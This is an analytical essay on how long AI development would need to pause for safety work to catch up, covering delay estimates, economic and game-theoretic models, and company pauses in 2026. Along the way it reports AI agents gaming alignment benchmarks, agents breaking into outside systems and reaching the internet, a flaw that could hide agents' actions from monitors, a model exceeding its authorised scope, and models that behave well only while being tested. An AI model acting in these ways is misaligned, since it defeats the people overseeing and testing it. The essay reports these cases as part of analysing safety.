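So AI can already speed up one kind of alignment work, in which researchers know what the fault is and have a reliable way to score a fix. The study provides much less evidence about other kinds. All ten faults had public benchmarks before the agents started. For flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals used a single published technique, which suggests that they were mostly refining ideas people had already had. Nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also tried to cheat in 39 of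 about 1,600 runs, for instance by building training data that imitated the benchmark. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they detected cheating, but their monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways in which handing the research over to AI could fail. The AI researchers could sabotage the work, or they could find no solution and say so. Or they could produce a convincing solution with an error that neither they nor any person notices, and developers would then build the next model in the false belief that it was safe. The paper treats this last failure as a danger even if the AI researchers are honest. One reason to expect it, given in a reader's comment under Leike's essay, is that thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human research groups make different mistakes and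 catch one another's.

Leike accepts part of this. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks where even experts can't easily say what a good answer looks like, and made little progress. He suggests having models repeat their most interesting findings many times, which would expose lucky results but not a mistake that every copy of the model shares. He also says such judgements take up only a small part of his team's time. They may therefore not slow the research much, but a wrong judgement about what to measure could spoil all the fast work based on it.

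If governments paused the training of stronger models, researchers could still get this help from the agents they already have, unless the rules also cut the computing power available for safety work. The pause would deny them the better assistants that later models might provide, but it would also avoid the risk of building those models.

### From years of work to years of delay

The delay needed is the number of years the work requires minus the number of years before superintelligence would arrive without a delay. If the result is zero or less, no delay is needed, provided that researchers use the available years to do the work.

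Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that, without a deal, superintelligence would come in 2030, about four years from now. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, about 21 years from now. That survey predates most of the progress described in this report, so its date may be too late. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the organisers asked about machines being able to do every job, the 50% date was 2116, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job.

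To turn the person-year figures into calendar years, suppose researchers have done 10,000 person-years of AI safety work so far, near the middle of the range. By Stephen McAleese's count, the field grows by about 20% a year. If that continues, the total work done also grows by about 20% a year, and multiplying it by *k* takes ln *k* ÷ ln 1.2 years. A job of 30,000 person-years, the top of the range for steam safety, is three times the present total and takes 6 years to reach. If the work is 10% complete, the total must grow tenfold, which takes 13 years. An Apollo-sized job is 350 times the present total and takes 32 years.

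| Assumed size of the problem | Years of work | Delay if arrival is in 2030 | Delay if arrival is in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 6 | 2 years | None |
| 10% complete today | 13 | 9 years | None |
| Apollo | 32 | 28 years | 11 years |
| A hundred years (Yudkowsky and Soares, assuming unlimited retries) | 100 | 96 years | 79 years |

The calculation assumes that people can divide the work freely, which is doubtful. In the Apollo row, the number of people working on AI safety reaches about 640,000 by the end, more than the roughly 400,000 who worked on Apollo at its height. P versus NP has no row because nobody knows how much work remains. With the earlier arrival date, the ten-year delay in Plan A fits a problem that is about 10% solved, and ControlAI's 20 years would not be enough for a problem the size of Apollo.

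The assumption about automated research changes the answer most. If AI made every safety researcher ten times as productive from now on, the 13 years would shrink to about three and a half and the 32 years to about 20. With arrival in 2030, a problem that is 10% solved would then need no delay, while an Apollo-sized problem would still need a delay of 16 years. This partly explains why Leike and Yudkowsky can look at the same models and disagree completely about waiting. But the factor of ten is only an illustration, and the evidence so far for any such speed-up covers only faults that come with a benchmark.

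The midpoint of a forecast is also a poor basis for planning when a mistake could be irreversible. The same survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Planning for that possibility means subtracting about one year, instead of 21, from the time needed for study. Even a problem the size of steam engine safety would then require a delay of five years.

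## When waiting is worth what it costs

Even if researchers need ten or twenty more years to make superintelligence safe, people would still have to decide whether that safety is worth what they give up in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age, and a superintelligence might be able to save many of them. Delays to medicines and golden rice have shown that the losses from waiting can be large and easy to overlook. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the two sides with simple mathematical models, in which the best wait ranges from none to millions of years.

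### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop wild land. A society that preserves a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but it can't get the forest back after cutting it down. So if people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an additional value, which economists call option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

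Suppose a dam would earn its owner $60 million but flood a valley. There is an even chance that the valley contains something worth $100 million, and otherwise it contains nothing of value. A survey will settle the question within a year. Building now gains $60 million and loses an average of $50 million, for a net gain of $10 million. If the owner waits, she builds only if the survey finds nothing of value. She then gains $60 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $30 million. Waiting is therefore worth $20 million more than building now, minus whatever a year's delay costs.

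The owner cares only about averages, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on her being cautious. But the survey has to be able to change her mind. If it were inconclusive, she would face the same gamble a year later, having lost a year's income. A study period for AI has option value only if the research might show whether a launch is safe and nobody else launches first.

Launching a superintelligence that might escape control would be about as irreversible as a decision can be, which favours waiting. But waiting also involves permanent losses. Unlike a forest, which is unharmed while surveyors work, people die during a wait for better medicine. Option value alone is therefore not enough to choose between launching and waiting.

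### Adopting a technology gradually

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster reveals this at a random time and damages the sectors that have adopted it. Some of them can then go back to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one and its damage. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

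The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up as confidence grows. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast if other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, because some sectors could suffer more damage and should wait longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Using the technology for one more year brings one year's gain, but a sector that gets stuck with it suffers a loss that continues and grows. Suppose a loss starts at $1 million a year and people discount the future at 5% a year. If the loss grows by 2% a year, its present value is about $33 million ($1 million ÷ 0.03). If it grows by 4%, its present value is $100 million, three times as much,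 while this year's gain is unchanged.

These results follow from assuming that some damage is irreversible and that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. If they could learn only by using it, they would learn less by holding back, as has happened with solar geoengineering. The model is also closer to iterative deployment than to a long study period, since some sectors adopt the technology early and a disaster mainly hits sectors that have adopted it. It offers little guidance on a single system that could kill everyone.

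### A risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom deals with that case directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make extinction from AI a serious subject, so many readers were surprised when the new paper leaned towards speed. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease, while a roulette player can stay healthy by putting the gun down.

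He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half of all people are older than about 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk, average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years.

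Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A person who cared only about the expected number of years would therefore accept any risk up to 97%. Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because this first model only compares averages.

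A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the arithmetic would be the same if the launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat a deadly lottery differently from allowing technical progress, and that the lottery would make people's lives very unequal. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what a government may do.

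### How long to wait

A heart patient can also put off the operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model likewise assumes that safety research steadily reduces the risk that a launch kills everyone. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p* the current risk, and *k* the rate at which that risk falls each year.

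Waiting a little longer has three effects on the life expectancy of someone alive today, measured here per year of waiting:

- The person lives through the wait, which adds 1 year.
- The risk falls by *kp*, and a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so the better odds add *kp*/*m*₁ years.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability *m*₀, and lose the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that an immediate launch would offer on average.

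Waiting is worthwhile as long as 1 + *kp*/*m*₁ is greater than *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁. Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

If the risk starts at *p*₀, it reaches that level after *t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*k* + *m*₀)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years. Bostrom gets the same formula in his Appendix A by finding the launch date that maximizes expected years of life. If *t* is zero or negative, launching immediately is best.

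If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 0.10 a year, it reaches the rule's launch threshold of 19% after about 9.5 years. (Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because he counts a 10% fall over each whole year, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.105.) If the risk falls at only 0.02 a year, the threshold is 54%, so a starting risk of 50% is already low enough to launch without waiting.

With a starting risk of 90% and the same slow progress, the wait is about 26 years. Nearly half the people alive today would die during that time, and the launch would then have a 54% chance of killing the rest. Even so, waiting raises a living person's chance of benefiting from superintelligence from 10% to about 24%.

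| Rate at which risk falls (*k*) | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
| 0.02 | 54% | None | None | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.10 | 19% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.50 | 5% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.00 | 2% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |

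The longest waits are justified when research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, researchers finish most of the work within a few years and people can stop waiting. A year of waiting adds almost no safety if progress is very slow, and people continue to die at the usual rate in the meantime. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about ten years. In this version of the model, waiting for decades is justified only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

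### Building quickly and pausing late

Bostrom doubts that safety research would advance at a constant rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have a system ready to launch, they can examine it in confinement and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as they run out of easier problems.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, by 25% over the next year, by 5% a year for five more years, and by 2% a year after that. A risk that began at 50% would be about 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The paper's best pause for this scenario is 1.3 years. Pausing for another five years would lower the risk by only six more percentage points.

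Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%. If someone could bring it forward, the best policy in the model is to build it at once and launch it after a 1.3-year pause. Most proposals for a study period instead put years of research before building the system.

This advice assumes that a finished system is harmless until someone launches it. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Bostrom does consider that the world may become more dangerous once AGI is near, for instance because more people can make biological weapons, and he finds that higher death rates shorten the best pause. But his model doesn't include a system escaping during the pause and causing the catastrophe itself. If that risk is large, hurrying to the point where the pause can begin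 is much less attractive.

These models also leave out option value. They assume the risk falls on a schedule known in advance, so nobody discovers that a system is safer or more dangerous than expected. Bostrom therefore adds a version with safety tests. This version starts by treating seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. The best policy in this version is to launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures.

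In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but the tests have to be accurate. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would be launched too early. Bostrom adds that decision-makers must be willing to act on a bad result.

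### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. That is good advice, because small changes to the model can produce very different waiting times.

For example, he gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years but gets the timing wrong. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die each year, or roughly 0.76% of 8.2 billion. His model therefore has more than three times as many deaths in the first year as a real wait would. Using 0.76% in the rule, with a starting risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.10, lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 20. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. The correction still favours a considerably longer wait, even if only people now alive count.

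These results also depend on the large assumed gain in lifespan. If a safe superintelligence added 20 years to the average remaining life instead of 1,360, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never would be 33%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would be about 20 years if *k* is 0.10 and about 50 years if *k* is 0.02. So a person who expects better medicine, but no cure for ageing, has a much stronger reason to wait.

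The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. Another reader objected that the model includes extinction but no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI.

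If people discount future years by 3% annually, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, which lowers the 97% threshold to 44%. Bostrom writes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But he calls 3% a medium rate, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes waits of 29 to 97 years at that rate when the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 1% a year. The 29-year wait drops to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, and rises to 4.4 years if, in addition, people are moderately reluctant to gamble with their lives.

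Finally, Bostrom takes the rate of safety progress as given, although estimates of how much work remains differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The rate would depend on what people did during the wait. A moratorium might move talented researchers into safety work, or deprive them of the AI models they need to study. If study achieves nothing, Bostrom's model leaves only the choices of launching at once or never launching, so someone who thinks safety research can't make progress may have a case for a permanent ban but not for a study period.

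### Other ways to save lives

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky argues that "now or never" is a false choice. He and Soares think it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence. But they think that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the sick and elderly people it was supposed to save, so those people would lose nothing if it were delayed.

Bostrom's model also largely supports a long wait if we use MIRI's estimate of the danger. With a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 36 years if it falls by 1%, and 58 years if it falls by 0.1%. If it doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about how likely a launch is to go wrong, and less than it first seems about how to weigh the benefits.

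Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other ways to help people who are dying now. Biologists can continue to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines, with help from AI built for narrow tasks. People who die before a cure arrives could have their brains preserved, in the hope that doctors can one day revive them.

Bostrom accepts that faster medical research would be a good reason to wait longer. He imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch might then mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years would today. One reader fairly complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could change his answer more than most of the things he does vary. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. New drugs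 would still need years of clinical trials.

Brain preservation is much more speculative, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve enough for later revival, but he notes that very few people sign up. Preservation may be a sensible gamble for an individual, but it can't yet do much for the 62 million people who die each year.

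### More money or more years

The benefits of AI also include economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In his model, study doesn't reduce the risk, so people have to decide when to stop using the AI rather than when to start.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the risk (here, 10) is greater than the value of a year of life divided by a year's spending. Jones puts that second ratio at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once it reaches 10, they should stop using AI.

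The stopping date depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income declines. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the ratio reaches 10 after 40 years. By then incomes have risen about 55-fold, and there is about a one-in-three chance that AI has killed everyone. If wellbeing levels off faster, as many economists consider realistic, people should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

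Bostrom notes that in Jones's model, people would accept a far greater total risk from AI if it also lowered death rates than if it only brought growth. As people get more of both, extra money loses its value faster than extra years of healthy life. The case for accepting a high risk therefore rests mostly on medicine, and someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods and better software should be far more cautious.

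### Whose lives count

Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for some particular person. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of later generations doesn't make it any worse. On an impersonal view, people who might exist in the future count too.

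Defenders of the person-affecting view argue that a person who is never born isn't there to be harmed, and that creating happy people while others suffer is not obviously generous. But if everyone alive became infertile and otherwise lived happily to the end, most people would call that a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view very little would have been lost. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic added that any earlier generation could have used Bostrom's reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality, and we might not be here if one had.

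Bostrom reached a very different answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. A civilisation that spread through space could last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

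That figure leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) includes it. In Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. If we replace the death rate of individuals in the earlier examples with the yearly risk *h* that humanity ends for some other reason, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*k* + *h*).

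Suppose *h* is 0.1%, which is only a guess. With a starting risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.10, the best wait grows from 9.5 years to about 39. With a *k* of 0.02, where Bostrom's model gave no wait, the best wait is about 118 years. A background risk of 1% a year would shorten the 39-year wait to 17 years.

Many people will find this answer hard to accept too, because nearly everyone alive today would die during a wait of 118 years, including those whom an earlier launch might have saved, mostly for the sake of people who don't exist yet. But people can give future generations some weight without giving them as much as the living. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the effect of people giving up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait would grow from 8 months to 11 years, and they could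 still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If they gave up half of their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom considers.

In the same discussion, one side questioned whether people care about the future even that much, citing falling birth rates, weak climate policies and a survey in which people didn't see extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on future ones. The other side mentioned nuclear waste, which governments plan to contain for centuries. This evidence suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they don't care at all. Even modest concern for future generations can add a decade to the wait, so Bostrom's short waits depend heavily on leaving it out.

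People alive today also have different interests. Under Bostrom's rule, with a starting risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.10, a person who expects to live ten more years should favor a launch within a month, while a person who expects 60 more years should favor waiting about 13 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should wait less. He rejects the argument that a longer wait is justified because people who reach 70 have already had a full life. Hospital patients over 80 usually want to go on living, he argues, and superintelligence might also make them healthy.

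A grandmother might prefer a later launch of advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom replies that the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks only his own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to deny responsibility by producing arguments for speed and then saying they imply no particular policy.

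That accusation is somewhat harsh. The paper's title makes clear that it concerns existing people, and Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. But the paper makes its comparison with surgery without that qualification, and readers will probably remember the comparison longer than the assumptions behind it.

Häggström's point about consent is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Nobody seems to have asked them about a ban lasting decades either, though some of them might die because of it.

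## Whether rival companies and countries would wait

Several companies, in at least two countries, are working towards superintelligence, so no single company can choose when it is launched, although calculations of the best launch date assume that someone can. Each company has to guess what the others would do if it stopped. A careful company that waits alone may give the lead to a careless one. If every company reasons like this, none of them waits, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

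### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, so both defect. People often describe arms races this way, because each side wants more weapons whether or not the other disarms.

The stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each does best by doing what he expects the other to do, since half a stag is better than a hare and a hare is better than nothing. Both staying and both leaving can last, because neither hunter gains by changing his choice alone.

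Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that your country leads the world. If the rival country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries want.

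If your rival is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, since finishing first means a lower risk of extinction and a result you prefer. But if your rival is going to wait, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith thinks avoiding that increase could easily be worth more to you than leading the world. If so, you would wait out of self-interest, even without a treaty.

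Carlsmith doesn't say how much each country minds losing, but the result depends on it. Suppose you score extinction as 0 and a world led by your own country as 1, and let *v* be the value you put on a world led by the rival. Suppose also that if both countries wait, each is equally likely to lead in the end. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. Your average scores are then:

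| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 | 0.4*v* |
| You rush | 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.4*v*)/2 |

If *v* is 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, because a country's better choice is to do what its rival does. If the rival waits, waiting scores 0.675 and rushing scores 0.5. If the rival rushes, waiting scores 0.2 and rushing scores 0.35. If *v* is below one-ninth, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is better for each country whatever its rival does, although both would still do better by waiting together than by racing.

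So the same extinction risks can produce either game. An American official who accepts all of Carlsmith's probabilities still faces a prisoner's dilemma if he thinks a world led by Beijing would be almost as bad as extinction. So does a Chinese official who thinks the same of a world led by Washington.

The example also assumes that people use the wait well. With *v* at 0.5, a country whose rival waits does better by waiting too only if the wait reduces the risk of extinction to below one in three. If years of research reduced it only to 40%, waiting together would score 0.45, and each country would be tempted to rush.

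Carlsmith also describes a case in which waiting is the only rational choice, because two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. Suppose both countries finish, and each system could independently kill everyone. If the chances of surviving the two systems are 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of surviving both is 0.2. Racing then scores 0.15, less than the 0.2 from letting the rival go ahead alone. This result holds only if the second project continues after the first succeeds, and a country with a working superintelligence might well prevent that.

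### Distrust and false beliefs

In a stag hunt, each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the example, if the rival waits, you gain 0.45*v* − 0.05 by waiting instead of rushing. If the rival rushes, you lose 0.25 − 0.2*v*. Waiting is the better choice only if you are sure enough that the rival will wait too:

| Value you put on a world led by the rival (*v*) | How likely the rival must be to wait |
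|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 23% |
| 0.5 | More than 46% |
| 0.2 | More than 84% |
| 0.1 | No likelihood is high enough |

Friendly rivals can wait even when they have a lot of doubt about whether the other side will. Hostile rivals need to be nearly certain, but countries that fear each other's victory also tend to distrust each other's promises.

A promise to wait is less likely to hold when more developers have to keep it. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do is 59%. That would be enough for someone with a *v* of 0.5, but far too low for someone with a *v* of 0.2.

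Carlsmith warns that distrust can be self-fulfilling. If a government announces that its opponents will obviously cheat, and so races ahead, it gives them a good reason to race too. He concludes that each side should signal as credibly as it can that it is willing to do its part.

False beliefs about the danger are harder to deal with than distrust. A leader might think the risk of extinction is 2% whatever anyone does, and be sure his country would win a race. With a *v* of 0.5, he scores racing at 0.98 and waiting together at about 0.74. He would rush if the rival waited, and he wouldn't want a treaty even if he knew the rival would obey it. He doesn't think both sides would be better off waiting, so, as Carlsmith points out, this is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence of danger might change his mind, but promises from the rival won't.

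If both countries use Carlsmith's numbers, each thinks its own system would be safer than the other's, and at least one of them is wrong. This milder mistake matters less. If both instead put the risk at 50% for either system, the confidence needed at a *v* of 0.5 would fall only from 46% to 42%.

### What a company loses by waiting

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the figures it had to publish show how much money depends on the race. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion (Anews, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026), up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). By 31 October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month earlier (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*). The company raised $107.3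 billion from the share sale and a private placement, and investors valued it at about $1.8 trillion at the end of the first day.

Anthropic can meet its commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure only if it keeps growing very fast. Anews puts these commitments at about $895 billion, roughly eleven years of revenue at October's rate, although only about $70 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to have positive free cash flow for a full year until 2030.

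A company that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that businesses have barely begun to use what existing models can do. He calls this a "product overhang", and thinks people would keep finding better uses for today's models even if training stopped for ten years. He admits that stronger models would do more, probably more cheaply. If he is right, companies would lose some of their future growth in an industry-wide pause, but little of their current business.

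A company that pauses alone risks losing its customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter. He attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, though he says seasonal demand may also have contributed. One quarter isn't much evidence, but it suggests that customers will switch within months if a rival has a better model. The commercial incentives therefore look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, since a company loses fairly little by waiting if its rivals also wait, but a lot if it waits alone.

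This is more true of a pause of months than of one lasting decades. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.8 trillion because of the earnings they expect from future models, and a twenty-year wait would destroy much of that value even if every rival waited too. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

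Anthropic's founders keep control through a special class of share, so its other shareholders have less power than those of most public companies. The founders could accept a delay that ordinary investors disliked, though they would still have to pay for the data centres. Google also owns about 13% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%, so if either slowed down and lost customers to Anthropic, its stake would offset some of the loss.

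### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for building stronger models. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

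Later that year both leading companies did stop some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
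| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its models' break-ins at other organisations |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

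Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety in August. The 11-day September pause was broader because it covered staff using the models as well as training them. Eli Lifland estimates that stopping the use of AI to build AI delays progress far more than postponing a training run, so the pause probably slowed OpenAI more than a similar delay to one large run would have.

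During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and restarted training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors.

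Outsiders had little say in when the pause ended. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival waiting for OpenAI to finish its repairs could have kept waiting for three weeks after training restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

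OpenAI's two pauses in training total 25 days. Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two, and one year is about 15 times as long as the combined pauses. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* is about 146 times as long, and ControlAI's 20 years is about 292 times as long.

The pauses show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, which none did when the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. But OpenAI stopped in September because of a specific security fault, and it knew roughly what it had to fix. A company that stopped until it understood how to align a superintelligence would have no known fault to fix, and its competitors would be catching up. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when the leading developer slows down alone and uses the extra time to work on safety. Such a pause can last only as long as the lead, unless the company is willing to fall behind.

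### What the companies say they would do

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast to go, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Employees in the industry have also called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

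This order makes sense for companies in a stag hunt. Evaluators are a small burden on a company, and they let its rivals see whether it is keeping its word, which makes waiting safer for those rivals. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to slow down if the other steps fail. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own.

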